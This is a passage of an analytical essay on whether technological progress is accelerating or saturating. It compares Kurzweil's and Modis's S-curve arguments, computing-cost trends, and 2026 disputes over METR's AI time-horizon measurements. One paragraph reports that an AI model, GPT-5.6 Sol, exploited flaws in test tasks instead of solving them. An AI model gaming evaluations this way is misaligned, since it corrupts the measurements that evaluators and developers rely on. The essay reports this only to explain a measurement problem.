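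These results are strong evidence against a decline in breakthroughs in the two fields. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or transport, where a new idea has to pass through trials, factories and regulators. They also do not show that breakthroughs now take little effort. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person. In Bloom's equation, AI could speed up progress by greatly increasing research effort, even if each unit of effort achieves less.

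A surge in results could also distort future lists of important events. Aaronson wrote in November that one AI-assisted proof would have been a top result of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it within days. If historians react the same way, a count like Huebner's could level off while discoveries accelerate.

The economic effect is still modest. US output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The agency has since raised its estimate of annualised growth in that quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). If the earlier quarters are unchanged, growth over the year would rise to about 2.4%.

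Growth of 2.4% is faster than the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but slower than the average of about 2.8% between 1947 and 1973. That rate fits neither a sudden acceleration nor a steady decline since 1990. A peak in percentage growth after the Second World War need not be a peak in the amount added each year, as with world population.

A slowdown since the 1970s may also be temporary. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) expect technological change to accelerate again after the 2030s, partly because ageing societies will need new medical and labour-saving technology. They expect the lasting slowdown only in the late twenty-first and early twenty-second centuries. Their dates depend on their own division of history into phases, so the dates are no firmer than Modis's, but a few years of ordinary productivity growth would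 fit both forecasts. Output per hour also leaves out much of technology's effect on life, including free online services and most of the value of better health.

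## Computing power: successive S-curves and Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agrees with Modis that each technology follows an S-curve. He expects acceleration anyway, because people who reach the limits of one technology look for another, and growth continues on the new curve. Evidence that a particular technology is levelling off therefore does not count against his view. Computing is his main example.

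### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. To apply it to computing, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines belong to five technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the fifth.

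Kurzweil gives an example of a changeover in *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and then transistors took over.

On a logarithmic scale the 49 machines did not form a straight line but curved upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted the formula

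C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

where C is calculations per second per $1,000 and t is the year. The formula's doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025.

He explains the acceleration with a simple model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, people's knowledge of how to build computers. They add to that knowledge in proportion to all the computing they do, which is their spending, N, times the power each dollar buys. This gives

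W' = cNW

where c is a constant. With constant spending, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, so does the relative growth rate, cN, and the result is Kurzweil's double exponential.

The faster-than-exponential part therefore depends on rising spending, which cannot outgrow the economy forever. The model also assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same percentage to knowledge, but Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling chip density took more and more researchers.

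### The arithmetic of successive curves

Suppose a technology levels off at 1 unit and reaches half of that in year 0. A second technology levels off at 10 units, a third at 100, and so on, each reaching its halfway point ten years after the last. Each takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The table compares their total with two variations. In one, the gap between curves grows by 50% each time (10 years, 15, 22.5 and so on). In the other, the curves stay ten years apart, but the factor by which the ceiling rises halves each time (10, 5, 2.5 and so on).

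| Year | Tenfold ceilings every 10 years | Longer and longer waits | Smaller and smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 68 | 19 | 37 |
| 30 | 682 | 104 | 124 |
| 40 | 6,820 | 134 | 264 |
| 50 | 68,200 | 888 | 390 |
| 60 | 682,000 | 1,109 | 455 |

The first total soon settles into tenfold growth every decade, or 26% a year, although each of its parts is a logistic curve. With longer waits, percentage growth falls over the long run, but the total has no ceiling because another tenfold increase always comes eventually. With smaller steps, the total follows one large S-curve that levels off at about 476.

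Growth can also be faster than exponential. If the wait for each new S-curve were a tenth shorter than the one before, infinitely many curves would arrive within 100 years.

The dispute is therefore about the supply of new curves, and the existing ones provide little evidence about that. The three totals differ by about a tenth in year 10, but by year 60 the first is more than 600 times as large as either of the others. Short slowdowns are also a poor guide to later growth. With longer waits, the total grows by only 29% between years 30 and 40, then more than sixfold in the next decade.

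### Modis's answer

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objected that Kurzweil extends a straight line on logarithmic paper just as naively as others extend one on ordinary paper. He also noticed that Kurzweil's double exponentials appear only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. If performance rises along one logistic while price falls along another, the relative growth rate of performance per dollar is

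k₁(1 − F₁) + k₂F₂

where F₁ and F₂ are the completed fractions of the rise and the fall, and k₁ and k₂ are their rate constants. This sum can increase for decades as the fall in price gathers pace, but it can never exceed k₁ + k₂. Two ordinary S-curves could therefore produce the shrinking doubling times for a while. Performance per dollar is still a sensible measure, since it determines how much computing people can afford.

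Modis then estimated how far computing power could grow. From the examples of population, US oil and microchips, he concluded that a process at its "knee" has reached between 3% and 28% of its ceiling, so it can still grow by a factor of less than 100. On Kurzweil's trend, supercomputers would reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, so Modis put the ceiling below 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰.

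The 3% came from microchips, for which Modis had assumed that Moore's law had five doublings left. His ceiling for computing therefore depends partly on another assumed ceiling for computing. The Internet also shows why the knee is a poor guide. Kurzweil points out in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that its early growth from 10,000 to 80,000 computers mattered to a few thousand scientists, while growth from 10 million to 80 million transformed society, although both increases look the same on a logarithmic chart.

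Modis responds to the idea of successive curves mainly by arguing that they form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He cites the stable chemical elements, discovered in four phases over three centuries, and Italy's railways, built in three waves. The smaller curves last longest near the middle of the larger one, and he provides a table for converting the length of a smaller curve into a position on the larger one. If product life cycles have shrunk to 30% of the longest, the technology is about 87% exhausted.

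Many series of S-curves may well end this way, but an observer cannot tell from the pattern whether the larger curve is itself one step of a still larger one. Modis's own population forecasts illustrate the problem. In 2006 he fitted a logistic to twentieth-century data and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In his 2012 chapter he fitted another to the record since the time of Christ and got 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times as many, by the year 2700.

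Windows 10 did not fit the pattern in the life-cycle table. Windows XP had lasted longer than any earlier version before its successor appeared, and the next two versions lasted a little over half as long. Modis placed the midpoint at XP and concluded that Windows was 69% to 80% exhausted and would stop developing by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP, so by Modis's rule the midpoint would have to move to Windows 10.

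*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) printed Kurzweil's reply directly after Modis's chapter. Kurzweil dismissed Modis's examples of saturation, including US economic output and the number of Internet users, because his own law concerned the power and price of information technology. He also pointed to software, noting that the time needed to solve a standard production-planning problem fell from 82 years to about a minute between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. He estimated from the physics of computation that trillions-fold improvement remained possible.

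Some of Modis's examples failed as forecasts. He predicted that US Internet use would level off at 72% of the population, but more than 90% now use it. He expected US economic growth to slow from 2013, but the economy added more output in the following twelve years than in the previous twelve.

Kurzweil's defence limits the law to information technology, which excludes the cases most likely to contradict it. In 2001 he had written that the law "applies to all of technology". A distant physical limit leaves room for more curves, but it does not show that people will find them in time. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who replied to Modis in the same book, thought the critical question was how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires. A curve could pass that point before levelling off.

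### Models with several curves

Forecasters can build more than one curve into the model from the start. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, describes growth in two logistic phases, which may overlap or follow one another. If the phases simply add up, the model has six constants, two of each kind in an ordinary logistic:

y = L₁/(1 + e^(−k₁(t − t₁))) + L₂/(1 + e^(−k₂(t − t₂)))

Such a model can separate two pulses once both are well under way, but not before the second begins, because the earlier data contain almost no information about L₂, k₂ or t₂.

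*Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) models the growth of one quantity under a ceiling that rises along its own S-curve as new technologies lift it. This describes computing better than a fixed ceiling does, but the forecaster now has to know where the ceiling will level off.

David LePoire's nested model, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, combines early acceleration with a later slowdown in one equation:

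y' = k[y(1 − y)]²

Here y is the fraction of the process completed. When y is small, the equation is nearly that of a hyperbola, y' = ky². The relative growth rate rises until y reaches one-third and then falls, while the amount added per year peaks when y is one-half.

LePoire divides the past into three phases, based on genes, brains and writing, which began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Each phase has about six steps, and each step is roughly a third as long as the one before. He suggests that the turning point may be near the present, and that change would then continue at a rapid but steady pace before slowing. The equation does not establish this, and steps dated in years before the present tend to converge on the present, as Modis's milestones do.

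### Aircraft speed records

Aircraft speed is a clear case in which no new S-curve followed the last one. A propeller aircraft set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, and a jet reached 3,332 km/h in 1965, so the record had doubled about every 12 years. The SR-71 spy plane raised it to 3,530 km/h in 1976, which still stands. If the earlier trend had continued, the record would now be above 100,000 km/h, more than three times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

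Astral Codex Ten describes the history as three or four generations of engines, each of which reached its limit. After the last one, governments and companies lacked the economic reasons to develop something faster, although a possible successor existed. The rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because a bomber had to carry it into the air.

In his answer to Lanier, Kurzweil accepted that transport was at the top of an S-curve. He argued that people had little need for a new paradigm because communication increasingly replaced travel. It may have replaced some business trips, but airlines carried about 1.7 billion passengers in 2001 and nearly 5 billion in 2025. People wanted more flights, but too few passengers would pay for the fuel and engineering that much faster flights required.

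The example matters because Kurzweil chose which technologies to chart. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near* accuses him of picking favourable cases and leaving out the many technologies that broke his law. Even microprocessor clock speed, one of his favourable cases, later flattened. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz processor in 2004, and its fastest two decades later ran at 6.2 gigahertz. Chip makers turned to processors that perform many calculations at once, so another curve did take over in this case.

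### Forecasts that Moore's law would end

Engineers have been calculating the limits of chips for more than fifty years. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead estimated that the shortest workable transistor channel was about a quarter of a micrometre, and manufacturers went below that in the late 1990s. In 1995 Gordon Moore expected Moore's law to last five more chip generations, and he later predicted three more, with an end in about 2015. Kurzweil said in 2001 that the law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide.

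In his 2012 chapter, Modis used Moore's estimate of three more generations, which would multiply the number of transistors by at most 8 (three doublings). He expected the ceiling by the late 2020s. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, so the ceiling was about 25 billion. In 2021, Apple released a laptop processor with 57 billion transistors.

In 2012 Modis also expected microchips to enter a slow period between S-curves, lasting until about 2030. General-purpose processors did slow down. Their speed on a single task improved by about 50% a year in the 1990s, but by only a few per cent a year by the late 2010s. Graphics processors, which later became the main chips for AI, kept improving rapidly over the same period.

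The industry's 2016 roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021. This forecast was closer to the truth, because much of the recent increase has come from larger chips and from joining several chips together. People can still disagree about whether "Moore's law" has ended partly because they use the term to mean different things.

### Computing in 2025 and 2026

The first three rows of the table use manufacturers' specifications and prices. The last uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

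| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the largest mass-produced processors | 2,300 (1971) | 208 billion (2024) | 2.0 years |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors | 3.8 GHz (2004) | 6.2 GHz (2024) | 27 years |
| Calculations per second per dollar, Nvidia's "80" graphics cards, 2020 dollars | 43 billion (2020) | 69 billion (2025) | about 6 years |
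| Calculations used to train a leading AI model | 5 × 10¹⁷ (2012) | 5 × 10²⁶ (2025) | 5 months |

The number of transistors per processor has kept to Moore's schedule. Nvidia's Blackwell, which joins two large chips, has 208 billion, and its successor for 2026, Rubin, has 336 billion. Transistor density has grown much more slowly in recent years. The 2-nanometre process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought into volume production in late 2025 fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area of a typical chip than the 3-nanometre process it introduced two years earlier.

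The graphics cards show how much the price of computation depends on the product. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips as a whole improves by about 30% a year, doubling in a little over two and a half years. That is still exponential growth, but much slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001.

His formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. A $999 graphics card released that January performs 5.6 × 10¹³ calculations per second with 32-bit numbers, or 9 × 10¹⁴ with much less precise 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure is arguably fairer, since Kurzweil assumed simple neural-network calculations. After inflation, the card falls short of the formula by a factor of about 30 with 4-bit numbers and 500 with 32-bit numbers, which puts computing four to eight years behind his schedule. Kurzweil had already become more cautious by 2005.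 AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that in his book of that year he expected 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s, which his earlier formula reaches in about 2026.

Computing per dollar has doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years since 2000, measured from the formula's value for that year and depending on the numerical precision used. Kurzweil was right that growth would continue far beyond the limits of a single design, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking. His sixth paradigm, three-dimensional computing, has only partly arrived. Manufacturers stack more than 300 layers in flash memory, but AI chips still do most of their calculations in flat silicon circuits.

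Modis expected demand for computing power to run out long before computers reached the limits Kurzweil described, as it had for thinner pocket calculators. So far, demand has kept growing. Nvidia's yearly revenue from data centres rose from about $3 billion to $115 billion between its 2020 and 2025 financial years.

This spending explains most of the growth in AI training. The computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, far faster than performance per dollar, because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. A training budget of $1 billion that tripled every year would exceed the output of the US economy within ten years. Gains from lower precision are also limited. Chip designers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and 4 bits, and each halving lets a chip do roughly twice as many calculations or more, but only two halvings remain before a single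 bit.

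## AI capabilities: the dispute over a sigmoid in 2026

The most widely cited measure of an AI model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that it was growing exponentially. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. Their curve implied a ceiling of about three and a half hours, but by May METR had measured horizons of 12 and 17 hours.

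### How METR estimates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people made timed attempts at most of them, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. AI models then attempted the same tasks several times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

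For each model, METR fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.6, so the curve puts the model's success rate at 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

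This curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. It describes one model at one time and doesn't imply that progress from model to model follows an S-curve.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, who would take longer than a colleague who already knew it.

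Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted the logarithms of the horizons very closely. Extending the line, they predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new tasks explain part of this shortening, since the old set gives 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. The doubling time shortens with both sets, which a plain logistic cannot reproduce.

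METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in early data can produce "wildly different" estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is the identifiability problem, so a good exponential fit rules out only a nearby ceiling.

### The February 2026 sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) considered a nearby ceiling plausible in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used METR's original time horizons for 15 models that led the field at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A plain logistic curve fitted to these points had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid in its 2025 paper, but put the inflection point far in the future.

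Ge and colleagues then built a second model to explain why growth could look exponential and still be about to slow. They divided capability into two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, the ability that developers train into a model to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The two technologies multiply:

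h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

Here h is the time horizon, b and r are logistic curves in the release date for base and reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. The fitted curves have their inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling them became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising. Without another breakthrough of similar size, growth would level off.

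They supported the idea with a theorem about the product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point a fixed interval after the previous one. The relative growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' relative growth rates. In the theorem, each factor's relative growth rate is close to 1 well before its inflection point and close to 0 well after it. With three widely spaced factors, the product therefore grows at a relative rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, and finally stops growing.

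The theorem is correct, but it assumes a fixed number of factors, each with a ceiling, so the total must level off. It does not show whether researchers will find another factor. It also describes growth whose doubling time only lengthens, while METR's doubling times had shortened. The fitted model can produce a temporary acceleration because of the "1 +" in front of the reasoning term, which works like the pedestal that Modis placed beneath a logistic.

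Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that their two-part model had more constants than METR's line, and that nobody had validated the assumption that base and reasoning ability multiply. They also wrote that the data alone could not rule out either view and that later data should decide which forecast was better.

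### Fitting minutes or their logarithms

The table gives the errors that Ge and colleagues reported. The third column is the square root of the second, which gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | What the fit tried to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes | Horizons in minutes |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes | Successes and failures on tasks |
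| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Logarithms of the horizons |
| Two-part model, flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes | Successes and failures on tasks |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Successes and failures on tasks |

The plain sigmoid has by far the smallest error, but it is the only curve that was fitted to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues warn that this makes the comparison unfair. The two-part exponential model in the last row becomes METR's exponential if γ₂ is close to zero, so fitting it to minimise error in minutes could have brought its error down to 340 or lower. Its reported error is more than eight times that. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting methods at least as much as the shapes of the curves.

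Rypdal's objection to the logistic fits for solar power applies here too. Fitting a curve to horizons in minutes makes the newest models outweigh all the others, whereas fitting it to their logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a curve that is 20% too low for this model is off by 35 minutes and adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, so even a curve that put it at zero would add only 29.

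The last four models in the data had horizons of 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, a steady rise of about 11 minutes a month from April to November 2025. A logistic is nearly straight around its inflection point, so a fit dominated by these four models puts the inflection point among them. On a logarithmic scale, the same rise is a doubling every eight months, only slightly slower than METR's long-run trend.

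The 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5, which would have changed this picture. Anthropic released it in November 2025, the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In December, METR published a horizon for it of 289 minutes on the original task set, with a very wide interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The doubling time from the 94-minute horizon of April 2025 to Opus 4.5 is about four and a half months instead of eight.

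### The implied ceiling and later models

The plain sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point on 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. A curve passing through about 103 minutes in early June has a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

METR's measurements of leading models released from February 2026 are all higher. Metavert lists them with their 95% confidence intervals.

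| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

These figures come from METR's newer task set, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose the most, by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion, to 5.3 hours, still leaves all four models above it, along with the entire interval for Mythos Preview. That model's 80% horizon, 3.1 hours, is almost as long as the original ceiling for the 50% horizon.

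The record's gains also grew instead of shrinking, which contradicts an inflection in June 2025. The record rose by about an hour and a quarter between April and November 2025, excluding Opus 4.5, and by more than 12 hours between November 2025 and April 2026.

METR's original exponential was also too low. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every 196 days, it gives 4.7 hours for early April 2026. The two-part model tracked that exponential until July 2026, so it was too low before its predicted slowdown began. The faster trend since 2023, starting from Opus 4.5, gives about 10 hours, which is within the interval for Mythos Preview. Several months of data were enough to reject the 3.4-hour ceiling, but they do not show which accelerating or exponential curve is right.

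Forecasters who expected fast growth were surprised as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the upper end of her likely range. Opus 4.6 got halfway to the 24-hour forecast within weeks, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

METR published the most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is already around the 40 hours at the top of Cotra's range. These results are also evidence against a general slowdown after June 2026, the second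 inflection that Ge and colleagues projected, although a few months is a short time to detect one.

### Epoch AI's out-of-sample test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed one weakness of the sigmoid study by testing curves on data not used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following months, then added the next model and repeated the process. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their predictions for the next six months.

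The analysis covered four measures of capability: Epoch's general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress since 2023 had sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, the steeper line means that the doubling time fell when reasoning models arrived.

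WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in speed could have gone undetected.

Epoch compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, but none of them levelled off. The test could distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but not assess whether a sigmoid fit better. Its data also ended in April, before the date in June 2026 when Ge and colleagues expected reasoning to pass its inflection point. Both studies attribute the recent speed to reasoning, but they disagree about whether that speed reflects a faster trend or a single boost that will run out, and Epoch's data could not settle this.

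Later scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale, show no levelling off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The new record was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, and GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly matched it.

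From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been trending upward by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Comparing two endpoints is rough, but there is no sign that the yearly gains are shrinking.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Many apparent S-curves in AI come from the tests. A score of the form "percentage correct" cannot exceed 100%, so it must flatten however much the models improve. Test designers often model the chance of a correct answer as

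p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises by the same amount every year without limit, the score still follows a perfect logistic. With a = 1 and ability rising by one unit a year, successive yearly scores around the midpoint are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The inflection point comes when ability equals the difficulty of the questions. A harder test taken by the same models would put it later.

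The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, because a task can always be longer, but METR has few long tasks to measure it with. The January 2026 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, but METR had timed people on only five of those. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer, and none exceeds 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

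With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the rest of the fitted curve. In a note on modelling choices, METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this edit could only improve the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which lengthened the estimated horizon. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research problems.

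Human times are another source of error. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too high. One correction lowers them by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

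Cheating can affect time-horizon estimates even more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in the tasks in some attempts instead of solving them. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

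These problems affect single horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data by a blogger using the name ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of about 129 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by five months. Reducing Mythos Preview's horizon by that factor would still leave it at 7.6 hours, more than twice the sigmoid's original ceiling. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

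### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Even perfectly measured time horizons might misrepresent progress. On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first step is much easier.

Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Their curves also predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the baseline on all 12 measures, and most of the improvement came from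 AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Suppose that ability rises by one unit a year, and that difficulty rises by 0.2 units between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks but by 2 units between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. The horizon then takes about ten weeks to cover the first tenfold increase and two years to cover the second. A chart of the horizon would show a burst of growth followed by a severe slowdown, although ability rose at a constant rate. If difficulty also rises slowly among tasks of several days, horizons could jump without any comparable jump in ability.

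This weakens any argument that relies on the exact shape of the curve, including an inflection point estimated in minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart on its logarithmic scale. The unusual stretch is short compared with the full range from seconds to days, so it hardly affects the overall trend.

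Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. Whether capability as such is growing exponentially or levelling off therefore has no definite answer. For example, steady gains in points on the Epoch index can accompany exponential growth in horizons measured in hours. A forecast stated in hours can still be tested, however, because anyone can compare a 3.4-hour ceiling with later horizons, however much ability an hour represents.

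A more practical limitation is that METR's original tasks are self-contained problems with answers that a program can check. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR had earlier found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths.

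Results on ordinary office work are also much weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Faisal reports calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put the 80% horizon on real tasks at 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. These are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than extrapolations from METR's chart. A 40-fold gap is a little over five doublings, or about 19 months if real-work horizons also double every 3.6 months. If they grow more slowly, the gap will widen, and METR's chart will become a worse guide to what AI can do for most employers.

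### The case for a later slowdown

The failure of the 3.4-hour ceiling does not make a later slowdown unlikely. The most specific argument for one concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method produced much of the improvement in reasoning. If a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, increasing that amount tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the share reaches 50%, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

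Some forecasters who accept that progress sped up after 2024 expect the faster pace to end for this reason. Early in 2026, they estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. They did not predict a ceiling, and they still thought the current pace pointed to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) in about three years. METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet. The period they named has another year left.

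Costs could also slow growth in the total compute budget. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If those rates continued, the largest training run's share of new capacity would double every year, rising from 2% to 100% in less than six years. Ge and colleagues assumed that high costs had stopped progress in base models by 2024. The later results do not test this assumption separately, because METR measures base and reasoning ability together.

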